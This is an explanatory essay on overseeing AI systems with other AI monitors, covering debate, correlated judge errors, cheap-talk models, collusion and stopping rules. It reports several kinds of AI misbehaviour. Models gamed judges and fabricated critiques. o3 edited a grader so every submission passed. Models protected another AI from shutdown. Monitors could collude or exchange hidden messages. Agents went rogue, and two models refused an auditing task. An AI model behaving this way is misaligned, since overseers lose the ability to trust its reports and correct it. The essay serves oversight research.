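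| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Approving a wrong solution is the error the manager most wants to avoid. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges made this error 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

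Debate helped only where the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it read the solution alone, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of trusting it. Elasky and colleagues examined samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 per cent of them after a consultancy but only 31 per cent after a debate, which suggests that it relied on the critic's opinion instead. The larger Qwen judge had done so in 99 per cent after a consultancy and 98 per cent after a debate. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the results cannot show which condition mattered, or whether both simply reflect how capable the models were.

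Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A company could therefore save money by using a single criticism instead of a long exchange. The result also means that the gains did not come from the step-by-step narrowing that the theory of debate relies on.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added maths problems, and debate then helped in five of eight pairings. But they suspected that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check for themselves. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. The high rates of checking do not rule out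 rubber stamping, because they cover only verdicts that the judge got right.

One of the maths results also suggests that debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution with no arguments. Its score was almost the same after a debate (0.746) but fell to 0.682 after a consultancy, where it heard an argument for only one side.

In the comments on the post, a researcher from earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate, since a lone consultant pushes the judge towards approving everything. The team replied that plain accuracy still rose by 10.8 points for the Gemini pairing, 10.9 for Claude and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing on code. The same researcher thought the set-up was not really adversarial. This objection is harder to answer, because the critic was free to agree with the solution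 and had no incentive to lie.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own. If C behaves the same way, it will be about as reliable as B. That helps the manager if B is honest and better than C at finding faults, but if B is the one lying, C may pass the lie on.

### Judges that already know the answer

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading the debates, but the same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The p-value in the table is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

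| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a very small model, got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline just missed significance. Its accuracy also fell with a single consultant, from 84.38 to 76.56 per cent (p = 0.041), so the problem may not have been specific to debate.

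Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were, so these results don't show that people are better judges. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so a debate could teach them little and might talk them out of answers they already had right. That also means none of them was much like a manager who starts with no idea of the answer.

Carro and colleagues tried to create such judges by telling each model to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50 per cent. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, and GPT-4o, from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. These figures look more like the human ones, but a model told to believe something may not respond to evidence as a person who really believes it would. The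 instructions also told the models to give up the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the experiment partly measures how they weighed one instruction against another.

Panels of AI judges did little better. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = 0.022). When panels of copies did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8 against 17.7 per cent with three judges). But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven that mixed different models (p = 0.006). The judges in these panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

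### Training AI systems by debate

All of these experiments used models as their developers released them. Training models by debate could make them more honest or teach them to fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early success with debaters trained against copies of themselves on reading-comprehension questions.

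Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model to produce answers that an AI judge approves of. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. The team at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed fixed during training. The larger model began slightly worse than the judge at the maths but soon overtook it.

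In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the vote, and the critic received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

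Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, these tricks did not take hold, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only a little higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed

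(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45 per cent

of the gap. The stability is probably worth more than the two points. On problems where nobody knows the answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop the ordinary kind of training.

This result depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also cite a concurrent project in which the critic learned to beat the judge with spurious objections even as the solutions improved.

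Training did not make the critic honest either. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it got more reward for objecting, and by the end it rarely confirmed them. If monitor B had been through the same training, the manager could learn almost nothing from the fact that it objected to an update; only the content of the objection could help.

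Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the solution's author could reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge. This differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, perhaps because a reply helps more when the critic has learned to make things up.

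In another test, the team rewarded critics according to the correct answers. Critics that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do it reasonably well, but those that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The team suspected that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent. Whatever the reason, B could identify exactly what is wrong with the update and still fail to persuade C.

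In one encouraging result, training overrode instructions to give wrong answers, apparently because a correct solution was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to overcome than an aim the model acquired in training. A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept fabricating errors, and the judge kept believing them, though the solutions still improved.

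### Letting the monitors settle it themselves

The judge would have an easier job if A and B could agree first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two AI advisers who gave different answers look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, up to five times, and a weaker AI judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

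The researchers used 620 expert-level exam questions on which the two advisers had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges averaged 62.1 per cent after this procedure and 49.2 per cent after a debate in which neither adviser could change its answer. They scored higher with the procedure in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and exam. On their own, the judges scored only 19.6 per cent, because the questions had more than two possible answers.

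The judges contributed very little to this. The advisers reached agreement at least 96 per cent of the time, and a judge whose choices the team tallied then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who ignored the discussion and always sided with the better adviser would have averaged 64.6 per cent, slightly more than the method achieved. But that judge would need to know which adviser was better, and the manager does not know this.

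The advisers did not always follow the evidence either. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer about 86 per cent of the time and a wrong one about 87 per cent of the time, so it was giving way whether or not it was right. Kimi K2 was more discerning, giving up correct answers about 27 per cent of the time and wrong ones about 48 per cent. Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both advisers settle on the wrong answer.

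The method assumes that both advisers are trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues think that it and debate are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest adviser. But in a debate, B keeps insisting that the update has a fault. Under this method, a dishonest A never has to change its answer, while an honest B that is as accommodating as GPT-4o might soon adopt A's. Both monitors would then tell the manager that the update is safe, and the manager would have to go back to B's first report to find the warning.

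## Do more monitors, or monitors with rival interests, help?

A company that does not want to depend on a single monitor being honest can install several. It can follow the majority of their reports, which works only if the monitors make different mistakes. It can also give them opposing interests and hope that at least one will expose the others, but this fails if all the monitors have the same goal anyway.

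### What a vote adds

Suppose monitors A, B and C each examine the update, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The formula for a majority of three human judges applies here too:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2 per cent.

Now suppose that some cases fool all three monitors, so that they fail together 8 per cent of the time. Each is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, so in the other 92 per cent of cases each errs only about 2.2 per cent of the time. Two of them rarely err at once in those cases, and the majority is right in 99.86 per cent of them. Overall, it is right in

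0.92 × 0.9986 = 91.9 per cent

of cases. The company has paid for three monitors and reduced its error rate from 10 per cent to about 8.

Unanimous approval loses even more of its value. One report of "safe" multiplies the odds that the update is safe by 9. Three reports multiply them by 9³, or 729, if the monitors' errors are independent, but only by about 10.8 with the shared failures. If 95 in 100 updates are safe, the chance of a fault is 1 in 172 after one report of "safe" and about 1 in 205 after three. With independent errors, three reports would reduce it to about 1 in 14,000.

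Each monitor scores 90 per cent in both cases, so these scores do not help the company tell which case it is in. It has to find out whether the monitors make mistakes on the same updates, and it can do that only for updates whose faults it already knows.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. A company that bought a monitor from each would have gained almost nothing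 from the second.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent against 51). Choosing a judge other than the model under review therefore doesn't fully remove self-preference, and one monitor's support for another should count for less if the two are similar.

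Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI answers. The correlation between their mistakes was 0.56, where 0 means the mistakes are independent and 1 means they always coincide. Using models from different developers made little difference. Pairs of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

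In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares the votes in both studies with what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli simulated the figure for independent judges in the last row, and the other two follow from the judges' average accuracy.

| Judges | One judge, on average | Majority | Majority if independent |
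|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok, first dataset (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 93.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, second dataset (Hossain and colleagues) | 71% | 68.0% | 79.6% |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 68% | 72.0% | about 94% |

Kohli also estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For n judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

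n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Some of their shared "mistakes" may have been defensible, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the sentences. But ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the low figure, since Kohli got a similar one, 2.0, on a test of choosing between two answers.

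Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, came closer to the manager's problem by including code review among their four tasks. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Running the same model three times and taking the majority barely helped. Models from different families did better, but still had a correlation of about 0.6 between the hidden scores that, in Li and Hai's model, determine their votes. If every monitor is right with probability p and every pair has a hidden correlation of ρ, the majority's error rate can never fall below

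Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For monitors that are right 90 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 4.9 per cent. An unlimited number of monitors would only halve the error rate of one.

The company can require more or fewer approvals than a simple majority. Li and Hai set the number by weighing the harm of accepting something bad against the harm of rejecting something good, and this cut losses by about 16 per cent compared with majority voting. Most of the improvement came from weighing these harms, and less than a fifth came from modelling the shared errors.

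Another option is to mix strong and weak monitors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, freely available ones, partly because the small models made many more mistakes. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on the first dataset. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone had reached 93.3 per cent on the same dataset.

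*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. At least one was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Adding monitors can likewise make it more likely that the manager receives a true report, without indicating which report is true.

These tests probably understate the problem for a monitor that faces a capable opponent. A system hiding a fault would look for one that every monitor was likely to miss, but nobody wrote the test questions to fool every model at once.

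### When a second opinion counts

Goldman used Bayes' theorem to work out exactly when an additional expert adds evidence. Suppose A has reported that the update is safe and B agrees. B's agreement multiplies the odds that the update is safe by

P(B agrees, given that A is right) / P(B agrees, given that A is wrong).

If B copies A, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio, which means B adds nothing even though it is as reliable as A. A monitor that agreed with A 80 per cent of the time, whether or not A was right, would also add nothing. But B need only be partly independent of A to be useful.

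In the example with shared failures, B agrees with A 97.8 per cent of the time when A is right and 80.4 per cent when A is wrong. B's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that A is right by only 1.2. If C also agrees, those odds fall slightly, because three matching reports make it more likely that this is a case all three monitors get wrong.

Goldman described two ways an expert can be at least partly independent of another. The second expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or they may study the first expert's reasoning, look for objections the first expert missed, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. For monitors, this could mean having A read the code while B runs it, or having B try to refute A's argument. The second method is riskier because a monitor told to check another's reasoning may just accept it, as some of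 the weak AI judges seemed to do in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can sometimes add weight even when they are not independent. Coady thinks that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Coady offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number, drawing on economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow the choices of those who chose earlier.

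A copied opinion could be evidence in at least one way. If a guru's followers are good at choosing gurus, their choice of this one is a reason to trust the guru. Similarly, if ten companies have tested several monitors and all chose A, their choices are some evidence that A is generally reliable. The manager should use that evidence when deciding how much to trust A, but should not then count ten identical reports on this update as ten votes.

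### Advisers with opposed interests

Voting treats monitors as instruments that sometimes fail. Economists who study advice usually assume instead that advisers try to get the outcome they want. They ask when a listener can still learn the truth, which depends largely on whether the advisers can lie.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers who can hide evidence but cannot fake it. If the decision-maker reasons well and knows what evidence might exist and what the advisers want, competition may be unnecessary. For instance, a manager who knows that every update has a test log can treat A's failure to produce the log as bad news. For a less informed decision-maker, competition is not enough in general, but it can help when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one adviser will want to reveal what another wants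 to hide.

A company can create some of these conditions. It can reward B for every fault that B demonstrates with a test the manager can run, and it can keep logs that neither monitor can alter. But a manager who can't read code may not know what evidence to expect. Some faults may also have no simple demonstration, in which case B can only assert that they exist.

Economists call such assertions cheap talk, because making them has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener cannot check them. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, considered two informed experts who speak one after the other about a decision on a single scale. The manager's decision might be how many days to hold the update back for testing. If both monitors want fewer days than is best for the company, the manager never gains from consulting the second one. If one wants too few and the other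 too many, consulting both always helps. Consulting both doesn't reveal the whole truth when each speaks only once, but it may if they can rebut each other.

This result favours rival monitors over extra monitors with the same bias, but only under demanding conditions. The manager must know which way each monitor leans, and may have no way of finding out. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* also requires that at least one of the experts not be an "extremist". A monitor that wanted the update installed whatever the consequences would presumably count as an extremist.

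Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that when a decision has more than one dimension, two experts can reveal the whole truth in almost all cases, however strongly their interests conflict with the listener's. An earlier draft, Battaglini (1999), gives a simple condition for this, which is that the two experts' preferred outcomes and the listener's must not all lie on one line.

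*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) explains the method with a budget that a policymaker must divide between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. The policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set the education budget and the left-wing analyst's report to set the military budget, and gives healthcare the rest. The left-wing analyst can then only move money between the military and healthcare, and has no reason to lie because he has no bias between those two. The same is true of the right-wing analyst with education and healthcare.

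The method fails if spending cannot be negative and the analysts are biased enough. Suppose the best budget is 50 for education and 50 for the military. If the right-wing analyst truthfully reports 50 for education and the left-wing analyst reports 70 for the military, the reports add up to 120, which exceeds the budget of 100. The policymaker knows that someone has lied but not who. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that when the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, every way of resolving such contradictions gives one expert a reason to lie in some situation.

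Battaglini's result has other weaknesses. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, point out that a statement about one dimension often reveals something about the others, which limits what experts will communicate. The result is also weaker when experts sometimes make mistakes, because each report then affects the decision on every dimension. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk*, partly address this problem by proving that experts can still reveal nearly everything if their errors are small and the range of possible situations is large enough.

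The manager's decision is close to the worst case for all of this, because it has only two options, install or don't install, and the monitors make mistakes and may have large biases. Still, the budget example suggests a useful precaution: asking each monitor only about things in which it has no known stake. If A wrote the update, A could review some other system's work instead.

Consulting more advisers can make things worse. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a listener who consults experts one at a time and can stop at any point. Some experts are honest, and others always want the listener to take the highest possible action. An extreme claim makes the listener seek a second opinion, so a biased expert is tempted to make a more moderate claim that sounds honest. To remove that temptation, all the experts have to report in broader categories, and the listener learns less from each. In some cases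 the listener does worse when there are more experts or when consulting them is easier. This happens because the listener cannot commit in advance to how many experts to consult. A company can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand which monitors will report on every update.

### Competition when every AI system has the wrong aims

None of the monitors may want quite what the manager wants. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, investigated whether competition could still give a user the benefit of a perfectly aligned system. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to the user's. If system i gives action a in situation y a score of Uᵢ(a, y), and the user's score is u(a, y), there must be weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

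w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

is never more than ε away from u(a, y).

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by rival drug companies. Suppose drug X is worth 0.5 to a patient and drug Y is worth 0.7, and each system adds 0.3 to its own sponsor's drug. X's system scores the drugs at 0.8 and 0.7, and Y's system scores them at 0.5 and 1.0. The averages are 0.65 and 0.85, each 0.15 above the drug's worth to the patient, so the biases cancel out when the drugs are compared. If the doctor were about to prescribe X, which Y's system scores at 0.5, that system could get Y prescribed, which it scores at 1.0, by telling the truth.

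Collina and colleagues proved that the same reasoning holds more generally. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no system can do better by changing its behaviour alone. In every Nash equilibrium, the user does at least as well as with one perfectly aligned system, minus at most 2ε. To see why, suppose ε is 0 and the user is doing worse than that. If any one system switched to behaving like an aligned one, the user would gain. The weighted average of the systems' scores would then rise, so at least one system must gain from the switch, which means that the original situation was not an equilibrium. (The proof requires the result of switching to be the same whichever system does it. This holds, for example, if an aligned system could always lead the user to the best action.)

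The theorem assumes that each system commits to a fixed way of conversing, and that the user knows what that way is and responds optimally. But the manager doesn't know how A would behave in situations A has never faced. If the manager did know, they could easily spot a strategic liar.

The condition on the systems' aims may also fail. Collina and colleagues suggest it could hold because developers try to give each system the user's goals and err in random directions, so the errors average out over many systems. But models share many of their factual mistakes, and they may share mistaken aims too. In the tests by Potter and colleagues, all eight models protected another AI system that faced shutdown. If every monitor gives extra weight to keeping other AI systems running, every weighted average of their aims does too.

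Finally, a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that a system could make by acting alone, so the theorem does not cover monitors that make deals with one another.

### Can people prevent collusion?

Monitors collude when they act together to mislead the people they report to, whether or not they communicate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in an online answer accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI systems to collude once they are capable enough to matter. As an analogy, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths who are divided into warring factions. The children pay informers from a chest of treasure, but this works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

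Yudkowsky and Soares think that adding AI systems to a safety plan mostly makes its failure point harder to see. They argue that if people cannot get one system to do good work, more systems are unlikely to help, because each adds new ways to fail. They also expect the systems to be most tempted to collude just before helping people build an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned ones would never get another chance at power. They add that today's models can already exchange secret messages, even when developers have trained them separately.

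The arithmetic supports Eric Drexler's hope that a single critic could expose a conspiracy, if the critics decide independently. Suppose 20 monitors know about a plot and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But 20 copies of one model would probably make the same choice, and the plot would then stay secret about 90 per cent of the time. Different systems are more likely to decide independently, and their different training and information would also make it harder for them to settle on the same false story.

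The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether AI systems' loyalties are as closely correlated as their mistakes. No one has measured this for systems capable of a takeover. The results on peer preservation are discouraging, but the models in those tests had no reason to expect a reward for informing on other models.

Informing also helps only if people believe the informer. If one monitor out of 20 reports a plot and the other 19 deny it, a company that follows the majority will side with the plotters. To make use of a lone informer, it needs a separate procedure for accusations that most of its monitors reject. Rewarding honest informers also requires people to tell true accusations from false ones. If people recognise a true accusation only half the time, the expected reward for making one is halved, and monitors may learn to invent plots.

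*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes looking for collusion directly, using separate overseer agents modelled on market regulators, with no stake in the other systems' rewards. The overseers would check results for suspiciously stable patterns and messages for hidden signals, and could refer cases to people. This would make collusion harder, but the overseers are also AI systems, so people would still have to decide whether to trust their reports.

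Researchers have also tried to detect collusion with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Earlier tests made the problem look nearly solved, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) added agents that had been told to collude and had refused. It found that the probes mostly detected the instruction to collude rather than the agent's decision to do so. Monitors that began colluding on their own would have received no such instruction.

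Monitors can also collude without exchanging messages. If A and B both have the goal of protecting the system that wrote the update, each can report "safe" and predict that the other will do the same. An overseer that reads their messages would find no evidence of collusion, and the manager would see two monitors that agree.

That agreement is more dangerous for the manager than a conflict. If three independent monitors are each right 90 per cent of the time, one of them dissents in 27 out of 28 cases where the majority is wrong. With the shared failures, one dissents in only about 1 in 64. A dissenting report gives people a reason to look again even if they cannot tell who is right, and they lose that reason when monitors collude. If a company's monitors disagreed every week last year but have not disagreed this month, the manager cannot tell from their reports alone whether they have improved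 or begun to cover for one another.

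## Can people simply stop whenever monitors disagree?

The manager can avoid installing a faulty update without finding out whether A or B is right. The company can adopt a stopping rule and hold back any update that either monitor objects to. B's warning then stops the update whether or not anyone believes it, and A can't get the update installed by contradicting B. A faulty update gets through only if both monitors approve it. This rule is probably the best reply to the worry that a dishonest monitor can neutralise an honest one. The worry assumes that people have to carry on while a conflict is unresolved, but under the rule they stop. The manager can also follow it without any skill in judging experts or debates.

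The rule prevents a dishonest monitor from pushing a faulty update through, but lets it block a good one. For example, B could keep a security hole open by falsely reporting a fault in the update that would close it. So stopping is a good answer only when doing nothing is fairly safe.

### When waiting is cheap

Suppose an action has probability p of being bad, a bad action does harm H, and holding back a good one costs D. Stopping is worthwhile if

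p × H > (1 − p) × D.

If 95 in 100 updates are safe and the two reports cancel out, p is 0.05. The manager should then hold the update back if a faulty one would do more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. For most software this is an easy decision, because the old version keeps running while customers wait a few more days for a new feature, and a leak of their data could do far more than 19 times as much harm as that delay.

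The decision is much harder if intruders are already inside the company's network and the update would shut them out. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) cites an average "breakout time", the time intruders take to get from the first machine they enter to others, of 48 minutes. A four-hour wait may therefore do more damage than the fault would have.

Medicine and war produce similar cases. A clot-dissolving drug can save a stroke patient's brain if doctors give it within a few hours, but it can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. If two monitors disagree about an AI system's reading of the brain scan, withholding the drug is as much a decision as giving it. An air-defence crew faces the same problem when its monitors disagree about whether an approaching object is a missile. A hospital or an army can choose a default beforehand, but the default will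 sometimes be the harmful option.

A company loses more by stopping if its competitors keep going. One with a rule to pause for a week whenever its monitors disagree may lose customers to a competitor without such a rule. Its managers will notice the lost customers but may never learn which pauses prevented a disaster, so they will be tempted to weaken the rule.

People also have to be able to stop the action in time. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes several cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI models under test attacked real organisations or projects. People took at least several days to detect the behaviour in every case, and weeks or months in some. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.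 The market-research firm IDC (2026) found that 35 per cent of security leaders could not shut down a rogue agent after deploying it. A stopping rule avoids these delays only if the monitors report before the agent acts.

### Nine thousand disagreements

A company installs an update now and then, but its AI agents act all day. Suppose they take 100,000 actions a week, of which 1 per cent are bad, and two monitors examine every action. Each monitor catches 98 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them flags an action, so the expected numbers of disagreements are

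- good actions: 99,000 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9,405
- bad actions: 1,000 × 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 39

Reviewing these roughly 9,440 cases at ten minutes each would take about 1,570 hours, or a 40-hour week for 39 people. Ten reviewers would get through 2,400 cases in a week, about a quarter of the total. The limit is oversight bandwidth, the number of cases people can examine properly in a given time.

Leaving every disputed action stopped would also disrupt harmless work. A harmless task of 20 actions would finish without a disagreement only about 14 per cent of the time (0.905²⁰).

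The reviewers would also find very little. Only 1 in 241 disagreements concerns a bad action, compared with 1 in 100 of all actions. This is because one monitor's approval is stronger evidence here than the other's objection. An objection multiplies the odds that the action is bad by 0.98/0.05, or about 20, while an approval divides them by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. Stopping over a disagreement is therefore worthwhile only if a bad action does about 240 times as much harm as a needless stop. (Both monitors flag 960 of the 1,000 bad actions, and the company would presumably stop those anyway.)

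So far both monitors have been honest. The table shows the rounded expected numbers if one or both approve every bad action but treat good actions as before.

| | Both honest | Only A hides bad actions | Both hide bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,208 (960 bad) | 248 (none bad) | 248 (none bad) |
| They disagree | 9,444 (39 bad) | 10,385 (980 bad) | 9,405 (none bad) |
| Both approve | 89,348 (fewer than 1 bad) | 89,368 (20 bad) | 90,348 (1,000 bad) |

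If A hides every bad action, disagreements rise by only a tenth, and an ordinary change in the agents' workload could easily cause the same rise. If both monitors hide every bad action, disagreements fall by 39. The number of actions that both monitors flag is a better warning sign, since it drops from 1,208 to 248 in either case, but it would also drop if the agents had stopped misbehaving.

The stopping rule still works well when only A is dishonest. B's objections alone would block 980 of the 1,000 bad actions. People who can recognise a bad action could also expose A by reviewing only 100 randomly chosen disagreements, which would contain about nine bad actions if A were hiding them and probably none if it were not. When both monitors hide bad actions, neither the rule nor the review helps, because no bad action causes a disagreement.

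Reducing false alarms would save reviewers far more time than catching more bad actions. If each monitor flagged 0.5 per cent of good actions instead of 5, disagreements would fall to about 1,020, or 170 hours of review. Raising the catch rate from 98 to 99.8 per cent would remove only about 35 disagreements. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made much the same point about systems that detect network break-ins. Because real intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be, and a useful system may need a rate that is unattainably low. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, used an economic model of a regulator and a firm to show that partial investment in AI monitoring can lead to congestion instead of deterrence, and that false positives matter as much as detection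 when human reviewers are scarce.

### How good are current AI auditors?

The figures of 98 and 5 per cent are realistic for some kinds of misconduct. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models as auditors of other systems' activity logs in October 2026. They used logs that METR had collected while testing AI agents on software and research tasks, and that human reviewers had labelled. The auditors were two models from METR's original study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs, though Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have persuaded them.)

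The auditors looked for reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, with the false-positive rate set at 5 per cent, the strongest auditors caught 98 per cent of the reward hacking (with GPT-5 as the auditor) and 71 to 81 per cent of the sandbagging.

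One case that every auditor caught involved OpenAI's o3 model, which had to build a system for solving a programming problem. The model noticed that it shared some code with the program that would grade it, and changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. It also explained this in its written reasoning, which must have made the cheating easier to catch. According to OpenTools, subtler cases of reward hacking slipped through.

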